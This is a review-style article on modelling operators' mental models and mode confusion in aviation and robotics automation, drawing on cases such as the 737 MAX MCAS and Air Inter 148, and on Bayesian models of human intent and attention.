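*A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (Moses and Shamo, 2013) uses the Therac-25 to demonstrate a way of modelling what an operator can know. An operator can tell two situations apart only if the information available to them differs. The paper proposes testing whether an operator's knowledge is sound, meaning that everything the operator is supposed to know is true, and adequate, meaning that the operator can always recognise when the system is behaving in a way it shouldn't.

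The Tyler operator's knowledge failed both tests, so by these tests the fault lay in the design. The settings on her screen were wrong, and nothing on it could have warned her before the first overdose.

Bredereke's *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion* describes a project on a self-driving wheelchair, Rolland, that came closer to modelling a real user. Researchers interviewed a user to obtain the mental model and worked out the wheelchair's behaviour from its program code. The two descriptions totalled 1,200 lines. Bredereke defined mode confusion as any case in which the wheelchair's behaviour, as the user can sense it, goes beyond what the mental model allows. This definition also covers automation that surprises users by not doing something they expect.

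### Conflicting models in the 737 MAX

After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a team led by Immanuel Barshi at NASA's Ames Research Center compared three models of the aircraft's trim system. The machine model describes what the system does, the interface model what the pilot can see, and the user model what the pilot believes. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, concentrates on the switch that stops automatic trim when a pilot moves the control column against it.

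| What is trimming the nose down | What happens if the pilot pulls back |
|---|---|
| Autopilot | Trim stops |
| Speed trim, another automatic function | Trim stops |
| MCAS | Trim continues |

An engineer with the full design could fully predict the result, but the pilot could not, because the cockpit did not show which system was trimming. The same action could have opposite results in situations that looked identical to the pilot. Degani and Heymann's test checks for this failure.

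A related paper, *Models of Human-Automation Systems* (Barshi, Degani and colleagues, 2024), identified two main design vulnerabilities and one usability concern. The first vulnerability was the unpredictable switch. The second was that nothing warned the pilot that repeated MCAS inputs were about to exceed what the pilot could counter by hand. The usability concern was that pushing the column always stopped nose-up trim, but pulling it did not always stop nose-down trim. Displaying MCAS activity could have made the switch predictable, but it would not have removed this asymmetry.

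Comparing the old and new 737s during development could have revealed this, since pulling back on the control column had always stopped the trim on the earlier model. But the researchers drew their diagrams after the accidents, when they already knew which switch to examine. The analysis therefore demonstrates the method well, but it is weak evidence that engineers would have chosen the right part of the aircraft to model beforehand.

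The switch also explains only part of what happened. The Lion Air 610 captain countered MCAS with electric trim as well as by pulling back on the control column. Barshi and colleagues themselves stressed that the crew's confusion began before MCAS first activated.

### Where the mental model comes from

Analysts can't observe a pilot's mental model directly. Rushby relied mainly on plausible expectations or training material, as did Rodriguez and colleagues, while the wheelchair researchers used an interview. Training material is easy to obtain, but it describes only what pilots should believe. An interview gets closer to a real person's beliefs, but those may be peculiar to that person, who may also leave out unconscious assumptions.

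Rushby argued that this matters less than it seems, because the purpose is to find designs that are easy to misunderstand, not to describe any one pilot's mind. He considered a reasonable mental model enough for that. This is a good defence when the search finds an error, since a belief that is plausible to an analyst is probably plausible to some pilots too. But if the search finds nothing, the defence is poor, because the result covers only the beliefs the analyst tried, and the questionnaire by Mauro and colleagues showed that pilots can give many different wrong explanations for the same event.

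*Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) still described extracting an accurate mental model as a challenge. It cites a proposal to start from questionnaires, then refine the model until it is the smallest one that keeps the operator safe. The "disconnect first" rule for the autothrottle is a model of this kind. Its small size helps in training because the pilot has fewer conditions to remember.

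### The growth in states

Each fact added to a model multiplies the number of possible states. A model that recorded 400 altitudes, 400 speeds and 25 modes would have 400 × 400 × 25 = 4 million states. Also recording which of the 25 modes the operator believes is active would raise the total to 100 million. Rushby considered tens of millions of states routine, and some techniques can handle far more by treating many states as a group.

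Analysts usually simplify the model. Rushby replaced altitude with two events, nearing the selected altitude and reaching it. This was enough for the problem he studied, but it would have hidden the problem Degani and Heymann described, which depends on whether the newly selected altitude is above or below the altitude where the level-off began. Adding one yes-or-no variable would let the model represent that difference, but the analyst would have to suspect that it mattered.

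Modeling the human operator more realistically makes the formal model much larger. Askarpour (2020), in *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics*, found that detailed models of human thinking take a lot of work to translate into a form a model checker can use, and must be heavily simplified to keep the number of states manageable. The simplified versions are then hard to reuse for another task.

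Rushby defends simple models on the grounds that searching all of a simplified model usually finds more problems than testing part of the real system. His evidence came from computer hardware and communication protocols, which contain no people. The claim is reasonable for errors in mode logic but much less certain for accidents in which the operator's workload or attention was decisive.

### Attention, stress and time

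In most of these models, the operator notices every relevant display and remembers every rule. Real pilots miss mode changes even when looking at the display. Rushby's model of a forgetful pilot is a first step, but the pilot in it can forget at any moment and is no more likely to forget during an emergency than on a quiet flight.

These formal models leave out the effect of stress, which may leave a pilot unable to use a correct mental model they have learned. On Lion Air 610, with the stick shaker running, the captain asked for the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed, but the first officer did not respond and later had trouble finding the checklist. Barshi and colleagues interpreted these as signs of stress, which reduces the working memory available for reasoning.

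The two pilots may also have held different beliefs. The captain kept correcting the trim but apparently never mentioned it. After 21 MCAS activations, he handed control to the first officer, who did not correct the trim enough. Rushby suggested representing each person's mental model separately, and this handover is a good reason to do so.

Wang and Pinto found that formal methods offered little support for uncertainty, and that research on modelling operators' beliefs was very limited. One of the few exceptions is a logic that can represent a pilot who doesn't know the aircraft's state and is unaware that he doesn't know it. This describes several pilots in the 737-300 experiment better than saying they held a wrong belief.

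The simplest models also omit timing, recording the order of events but not how long they take. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combined a search of this kind with a simulation that includes timing. For the original MCAS, a search could easily have found the sequence in which the system repeatedly trims the nose down and the pilot never fully corrects it. To judge how likely that was, engineers would also have needed to know how far a pilot under stress would trim back in the five seconds before the next input.

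## Models that predict or infer what the operator will do

A formal search can find a sequence of events that would confuse an operator, but it usually doesn't estimate how likely the operator is to notice or how long a response will take. Human factors researchers build models to estimate both before a design goes into use. Robotics researchers build different models that run inside the machine, infer what a person wants from their actions, and predict what they will do next.

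### Will the pilot notice?

The best-known attention model, SEEV, predicts where a pilot will look. It divides the cockpit into areas, such as the altimeter or the view outside, and scores each one. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, gives the formula:

chance of looking = salience − effort + expectancy + value

Salience is how much an area stands out, and effort is how much work it takes to move the eyes there. Expectancy is how often something changes in the area, and value is how much the pilot's task depends on it. Pilots seldom look at a display that rarely changes and sits off to one side, even if it matters.

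*Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) uses an extended version of the model that adds an event the pilot should notice. A simulated eye moves twice a second between parts of the cockpit, and the program counts a miss if the eye doesn't reach the event within 7.5 seconds. The predicted miss rate is the share of 1,000 runs that end in a miss.

Researchers compared the predictions with pooled results from 25 studies in realistic cockpit simulators, in which pilots missed 32% of unexpected events. Pilots missed half of the unexpected events outside the window when these were the first surprise of the experiment, but 23% when something had already gone wrong. A "highway in the sky" display, which shows the planned path ahead of the aircraft, drew attention away from the window. Pilots missed 55% of the most surprising outside events with the display and 33%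 without it.

Across six conditions, the correlation between predicted and observed miss rates was 0.73. All six predictions were within 14 percentage points of the observed rates, and four were within 7. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because six unrelated pairs of numbers would show a correlation that strong about one time in ten. Wickens and colleagues also had no firm basis for the 7.5-second limit and chose it partly because it best matched these results, so the test was not fully independent.

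The model is more useful for comparing designs than for predicting exact miss rates. For a proposed procedure in which pilots monitor nearby traffic on a cockpit display, it predicted that a lone pilot would miss 52% of very surprising outside events. Adding an engine failure raised the predicted rate to 83%. The true rates could be quite different, but the increase is a good reason to test that combination in a simulator.

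### Design tools for rare failures

*Implementing Lumberjacks and Black Swans Into Model-Based Tools to Support Human–Automation Interaction* (Sebok and Wickens, 2017) describes three tools that build on the lumberjack effect and on "black swans", failures so rare that operators don't expect them.

| System | What the designer enters | What the tool predicts | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight management system | Layout of displays and controls, modes and what triggers them | Likely problems for pilots, as traffic-light ratings | Five raters used it on three systems, and the ranking matched expectations |
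| Robotic arm | The task and how much of it is automated | Where the operator looks, and the chance of missing a failure | Correlation of 0.97 across three degrees of automation |
| Spacecraft air supply | Degree of automation, its reliability, how noticeable the failure is | Time to detect and repair a fault | Correlations of 0.99 for detection and 0.88 for repair, across four conditions |

Each of these high correlations comes from only three or four points. They also measure only whether the predictions rise and fall with the results, not whether the two agree. If a tool predicted miss rates of 10, 20 and 30% and people missed 20, 40 and 60%, the correlation would still be 1.

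In the robotic arm experiment, participants practised for several hours with automation that always worked. On the seventh trial, incorrect coordinates directed the arm into a table. As the model predicted, people did worst when an autopilot was moving the arm, but their performance was even worse than predicted. Wickens attributes this to people looking at the display without paying attention to it. SEEV can't represent this "looking-but-not-seeing", which Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens had studied by tracking pilots' eye movements.

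The validation of the flight management tool is even weaker. A random ranking of three systems would match the experts' ranking one time in six. The test also did not measure pilots' performance, so it shows only that the tool agrees with experts.

The air-supply tool in Sebok, Wickens and Sargent's *Development, Testing, and Validation of a Model-Based Tool to Predict Operator Responses* adds up scores for the degree of automation, its reliability and the lack of an alert, then lengthens the operator's task times based on the total. High reliability increases this penalty because the operator is less prepared for a failure. The alert penalty applies if a display keeps showing data from a failed sensor, but not if it goes blank. It would have applied to the altimeter on Turkish Airlines 1951, which read -8 feet with no failure flag.

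When ten NASA staff tried an early version of the tool, one of them got identical fatigue results for very different conditions. The tool's designers specialized in operator error, but they had included two menus for sleep histories, and users could easily choose the wrong one.

### The approximately rational person

These tools predict how operators will do on average. A robot working with someone needs a prediction about that person at that moment. Many robotics researchers assume that people are approximately rational, meaning that they usually choose actions that serve their goals but sometimes don't. The probability of an action is then:

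P(a | s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) ÷ the sum of exp(β × Q(s, a′)) over every available action a′

- **s** is the situation and **a** is the action.
- **Q(s, a)** is the action's value, meaning how well it serves the person's goal, including what they can do afterwards.
- **β** (beta) sets how strongly value affects the choice. At zero, every action is equally likely. At very high values, the person almost always picks the best one.
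- **exp** is the exponential function, so exp(1) is about 2.72.
- **The sum** makes the probabilities add up to 1.

If two actions have values of 1 and 0 and β is 4, the better one has a probability of 54.6 ÷ (54.6 + 1), or 98.2%. The other has 1.8%.

A program can also use the formula in reverse to infer a goal from an action, a method called Bayesian inverse planning. It starts with a probability for each goal, multiplies it by the chance of the action given that goal, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

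### Misreading a confused pilot

Suppose an autopilot has the two descent modes involved in the Air Inter 148 accident, and the pilot can enter either 33 or 08. In vertical speed mode, these entries set a descent rate of 3,300 or 800 feet per minute. In flight path angle mode, they set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, which is normal, or 0.8 degrees, which is too shallow. The pilot wants a normal descent and enters 33, thinking the autopilot is in flight path angle mode, but it is in vertical speed mode.

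An assistance program tries to infer what the pilot wants. In this invented example, 90% of pilots at this point want a normal descent and 10% want a fast one. An entry has a value of 1 if the pilot expects it to give the descent they want and 0 if not, and β is 4. The program assumes that the pilot knows the mode:

- Normal descent: 0.9 × 0.018 = 0.016
- Fast descent: 0.1 × 0.982 = 0.098

The program therefore gives an 86% probability that the pilot wants a fast descent, which leaves little reason for a warning. The mistake gets worse if the program assumes a more rational pilot. With β at 10, the probability is over 99.9%.

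Suppose the model also includes the pilot's belief about the mode as a hidden variable, and one pilot in ten is wrong about the mode. A pilot who wants a fast descent but believes flight path angle mode is active expects neither entry to produce one, so the two entries are equally likely.

| Descent the pilot wants | Mode the pilot believes is active | Probability before the entry | Chance of entering 33 | Probability after the entry |
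|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Vertical speed (correct) | 81% | 1.8% | 7% |
| Normal | Flight path angle (wrong) | 9% | 98.2% | 45% |
| Fast | Vertical speed (correct) | 9% | 98.2% | 45% |
| Fast | Flight path angle (wrong) | 1% | 50% | 3% |

The probability that the pilot wants a fast descent drops from 86% to 48%. The program still can't distinguish a confused pilot from one in a hurry, but there is now good reason for it to ask the pilot whether the fast descent is intended.

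Context can help. If only one pilot in 100 would want such a fast descent at that point, the same calculation gives a 79% probability that the pilot wants a normal descent and has the mode wrong. But the calculation needs these starting probabilities, and nobody knows how often pilots misread a mode.

### Inferring a user's mistaken model

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) applied this idea to beliefs about how a vehicle moves. Their program first analyzes people's actions in tasks with known goals to find the rules of motion under which those actions would have made the most sense. It then uses those rules to infer where a person is trying to go, and chooses the control input that will actually take them there.

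Twelve people tested the method in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. After a short practice, each person played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without. Unassisted players often crashed, apparently because they underestimated gravity. The rules of a slower game best explained their actions. With assistance, they landed successfully much more often and crashed much less. Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

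The experiment shows that the assistance worked, but it is weaker evidence that the program had correctly inferred what the players believed. The assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which might have helped players whatever they believed, and the study did not test slowing the craft alone. Reddy and colleagues acknowledged that people may know the real rules but be unable to plan with them fast enough. This difference matters in a cockpit because a pilot with a false belief needs information, while an overloaded pilot needs less to do.

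The method also assumes that the user's beliefs stay the same, whereas mode confusion can begin with a single unnoticed change. The program assisted each player using data from earlier players, so it had learned a misconception they shared. It might therefore work better for a misunderstanding common among pilots, such as one about the 777's HOLD mode, than for one pilot's unusual belief.

### Lowering confidence in the prediction

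A machine can also become more cautious without working out why a person is behaving unexpectedly. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) treat β as a measure of how well the robot's model explains the person's behavior, instead of how rational the person is. Their program updates the probabilities of about ten values of β as the person moves.

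In the descent example, suppose the program models only normal descents and initially assigns a 50% probability to each of β = 4 and β = 0. The chance of an entry of 33 is 1.8% if β = 4 and 50% if β = 0. After this entry, the program lowers the probability of β = 4 to 3.5%. It can no longer predict the next entry with much confidence, but that is safer than making a wrong prediction with high confidence.

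Fisac and colleagues recorded 16 people walking 48 paths across a room, then replayed the paths in a simulation with a small drone. They compared their method, which adjusts the drone's confidence in its predictions of where a person will walk, with versions that kept confidence fixed at a high or low level. All three did about equally well when people walked straight to a known goal. When people stepped around a coffee spill that the program didn't account for, the adaptive drone generally kept farther away from them and arrived sooner. When people headed for an unknown goal, it kept about as far away as the other two did but arrived several seconds sooner.

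The method assumes that people won't react to the drone, and the people in the recordings had no chance to react to it. That is reasonable for a small drone in a large room, but a pilot reacts constantly to the automation. The drone also has an obvious cautious option, keeping its distance. When a 737 MAX pilot trimmed against the original MCAS, the cautious response to a false sensor reading was for MCAS to stop trimming, but in a real approach to a stall this would have removed the function when it was needed.

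### What recent work has added

Since 2025, researchers have made these methods faster and more flexible, but have mostly tested them on simple tasks or simulated people. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) builds on the work of Fisac and colleagues, using hardware to speed up the calculations. *AutoToM* (2025) automates the choice of which beliefs and goals to include in a model. This could help in the descent example, where the first calculation failed because it left out the pilot's belief about the mode. But its tests use benchmark questions about what people think, not operators at work.

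*SAFe-Copilot* (2025) describes a system that chooses between a driver's plan and an automated one. Part of its evaluation used a deliberately imperfect "mock human", which can make only the mistakes its programmers thought of. *Embodiment-aware control by inference over the operator* (2026) is also a simulation study.

In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025), pilots with different levels of experience received false position data in three simulated flights. Novices often trusted the GPS and stuck to their first assumptions despite contradictory signs, although student pilots reported lower confidence. Experts were more cautious but could also fall back on biased reasoning when the cues were unclear. A program that used the same β and starting probabilities for every pilot would not account for these differences, and asking pilots how confident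 they felt might make its predictions worse.

*AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) tested a cockpit assistant with novice and expert pilots. The assistant adapts its guidance to the pilot's mental state. The paper's materials include a preflight checklist, a task very different from an emergency takeover.

In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025), participants monitored a simulated autopilot and took over with a joystick when it failed, but the tasks came from a NASA set meant for non-pilots. The researchers had also told participants that the autopilot would disengage after two flight computers failed in succession, a much clearer warning than the crew of Air France 447 received. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) compares manual driving with shared steering and with control that passes between driver and automation. Each drive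 lasted less than two minutes, at a fixed speed.

None of these studies tested whether a machine could infer a trained operator's false belief during an unexpected handover.

### Ambiguous actions and rare emergencies

Different combinations of beliefs and goals can explain the same action, as the descent example showed. Reddy and colleagues ran into an extreme case. If a program has data on someone doing only one task, a belief that every action leads straight to the goal can explain anything that person does. Observing several tasks helps, as does assuming at the start that people's beliefs are close to reality. In a simulation, learning beliefs first from tasks with known goals worked much better than learning beliefs and goals together.

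Predicting what the operator will do is easier in aviation because the crew's immediate goal is often known from their clearance or the stored route. An assistance program with access to the crew's clearance for a normal approach could largely rule out a deliberate descent at 3,300 feet per minute. But clearances change, and pilots sometimes have to deviate from them in an emergency, when a wrong guess would matter most.

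Stress is harder to include. A lower β makes a person's choices more random, but operators under stress may repeat the same mistake. The pilot flying Air France 447, for example, mostly kept the nose up for minutes. Wang and Pinto also point out that hidden states such as workload and situation awareness are hard to define and measure, and that different measures of workload often give conflicting results. They still consider these states useful in engineering models.

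Accidents are too rare to provide much training data, and their records often lack the necessary detail. Wickens and colleagues had planned to include accident reports in their comparison. But in nearly all the relevant reports the pilots had eventually noticed the problem, and it was very hard to tell when they had noticed it without video or eye tracking. Simulators and near-misses can provide more examples, though pilots in a simulator usually expect something to go wrong.

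Even a program that worked well could give mostly false alarms, because mode confusion is rare. Suppose it occurs on one flight in 1,000, and a program detects 90% of cases but gives a false alarm on 1% of other flights. In 100,000 flights, the program would detect 90 of the 100 real cases and produce 999 false alarms. About 92% of its alarms would be false, and crews might learn to ignore them. A discreet prompt to check the mode would be easier to justify than an alarm or an automatic correction.

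### When both sides adapt

People change their behaviour when a machine helps them. Lunar Lander players made 84 control actions a minute with assistance and 18 without it, so assisted players no longer played like the people the program had learned from. People may also adapt deliberately, which is the subject of *Intentional user adaptation to shared control assistance* (2024), cited in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025).

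A program that adapts to its operator could make a handover harder. Suppose a driver turns the steering wheel 20 degrees when 10 would be enough. The program learns this and halves the input. The car feels sluggish, so the driver starts turning the wheel 40 degrees, and the program cuts the input to a quarter. If the program then switches off, the car receives the full 40 degrees, four times the angle needed.

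Designers can include a person's willingness to adapt in the model. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in shared autonomy* (2017) proposes that a robot estimate this willingness, then guide people who are willing to adapt and defer to those who aren't. But this adds another hidden variable for the robot to infer from the same actions.

### Designs that need less prediction

If a machine shows the operator what it has inferred, the operator can correct it. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a robot arm moves clearly towards the object it has inferred the user wants, so the user can see a mistake early. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) tested visual and audible feedback with 25 people on two assistive tasks. Feedback helped the person and the robot settle on a shared goal sooner, but showing everything the robot had inferred was not necessarily best for trust. Pilots miss mode annunciations,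 so they could miss this kind of feedback too, although a robot arm moving the wrong way is probably harder to overlook than a small green annunciation.

A machine can also show the operator the information it is using. Wickens describes an experiment in which 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended ways to keep aircraft apart. After working perfectly for some time, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would have brought an aircraft too close to another. Half the participants had an extra side-view display of the aircraft's altitudes, and this first failure affected their performance much less than that of the others. The display helped them check the advice without the designers having to predict what each person would believe.

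Another option is to limit how much the machine changes the person's input. *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes a filter for simulated racing cars that changes the driver's action only as much as needed to stay within a safety limit. Its study of 83 participants compared the filter with a different one and with no filter. The filter doesn't have to infer why the driver is steering towards a wall, but it needs accurate sensors and a correct definition of what is safe. The original MCAS, which also didn't infer the pilot's intentions, repeatedly trimmed the nose down because of a false sensor reading.
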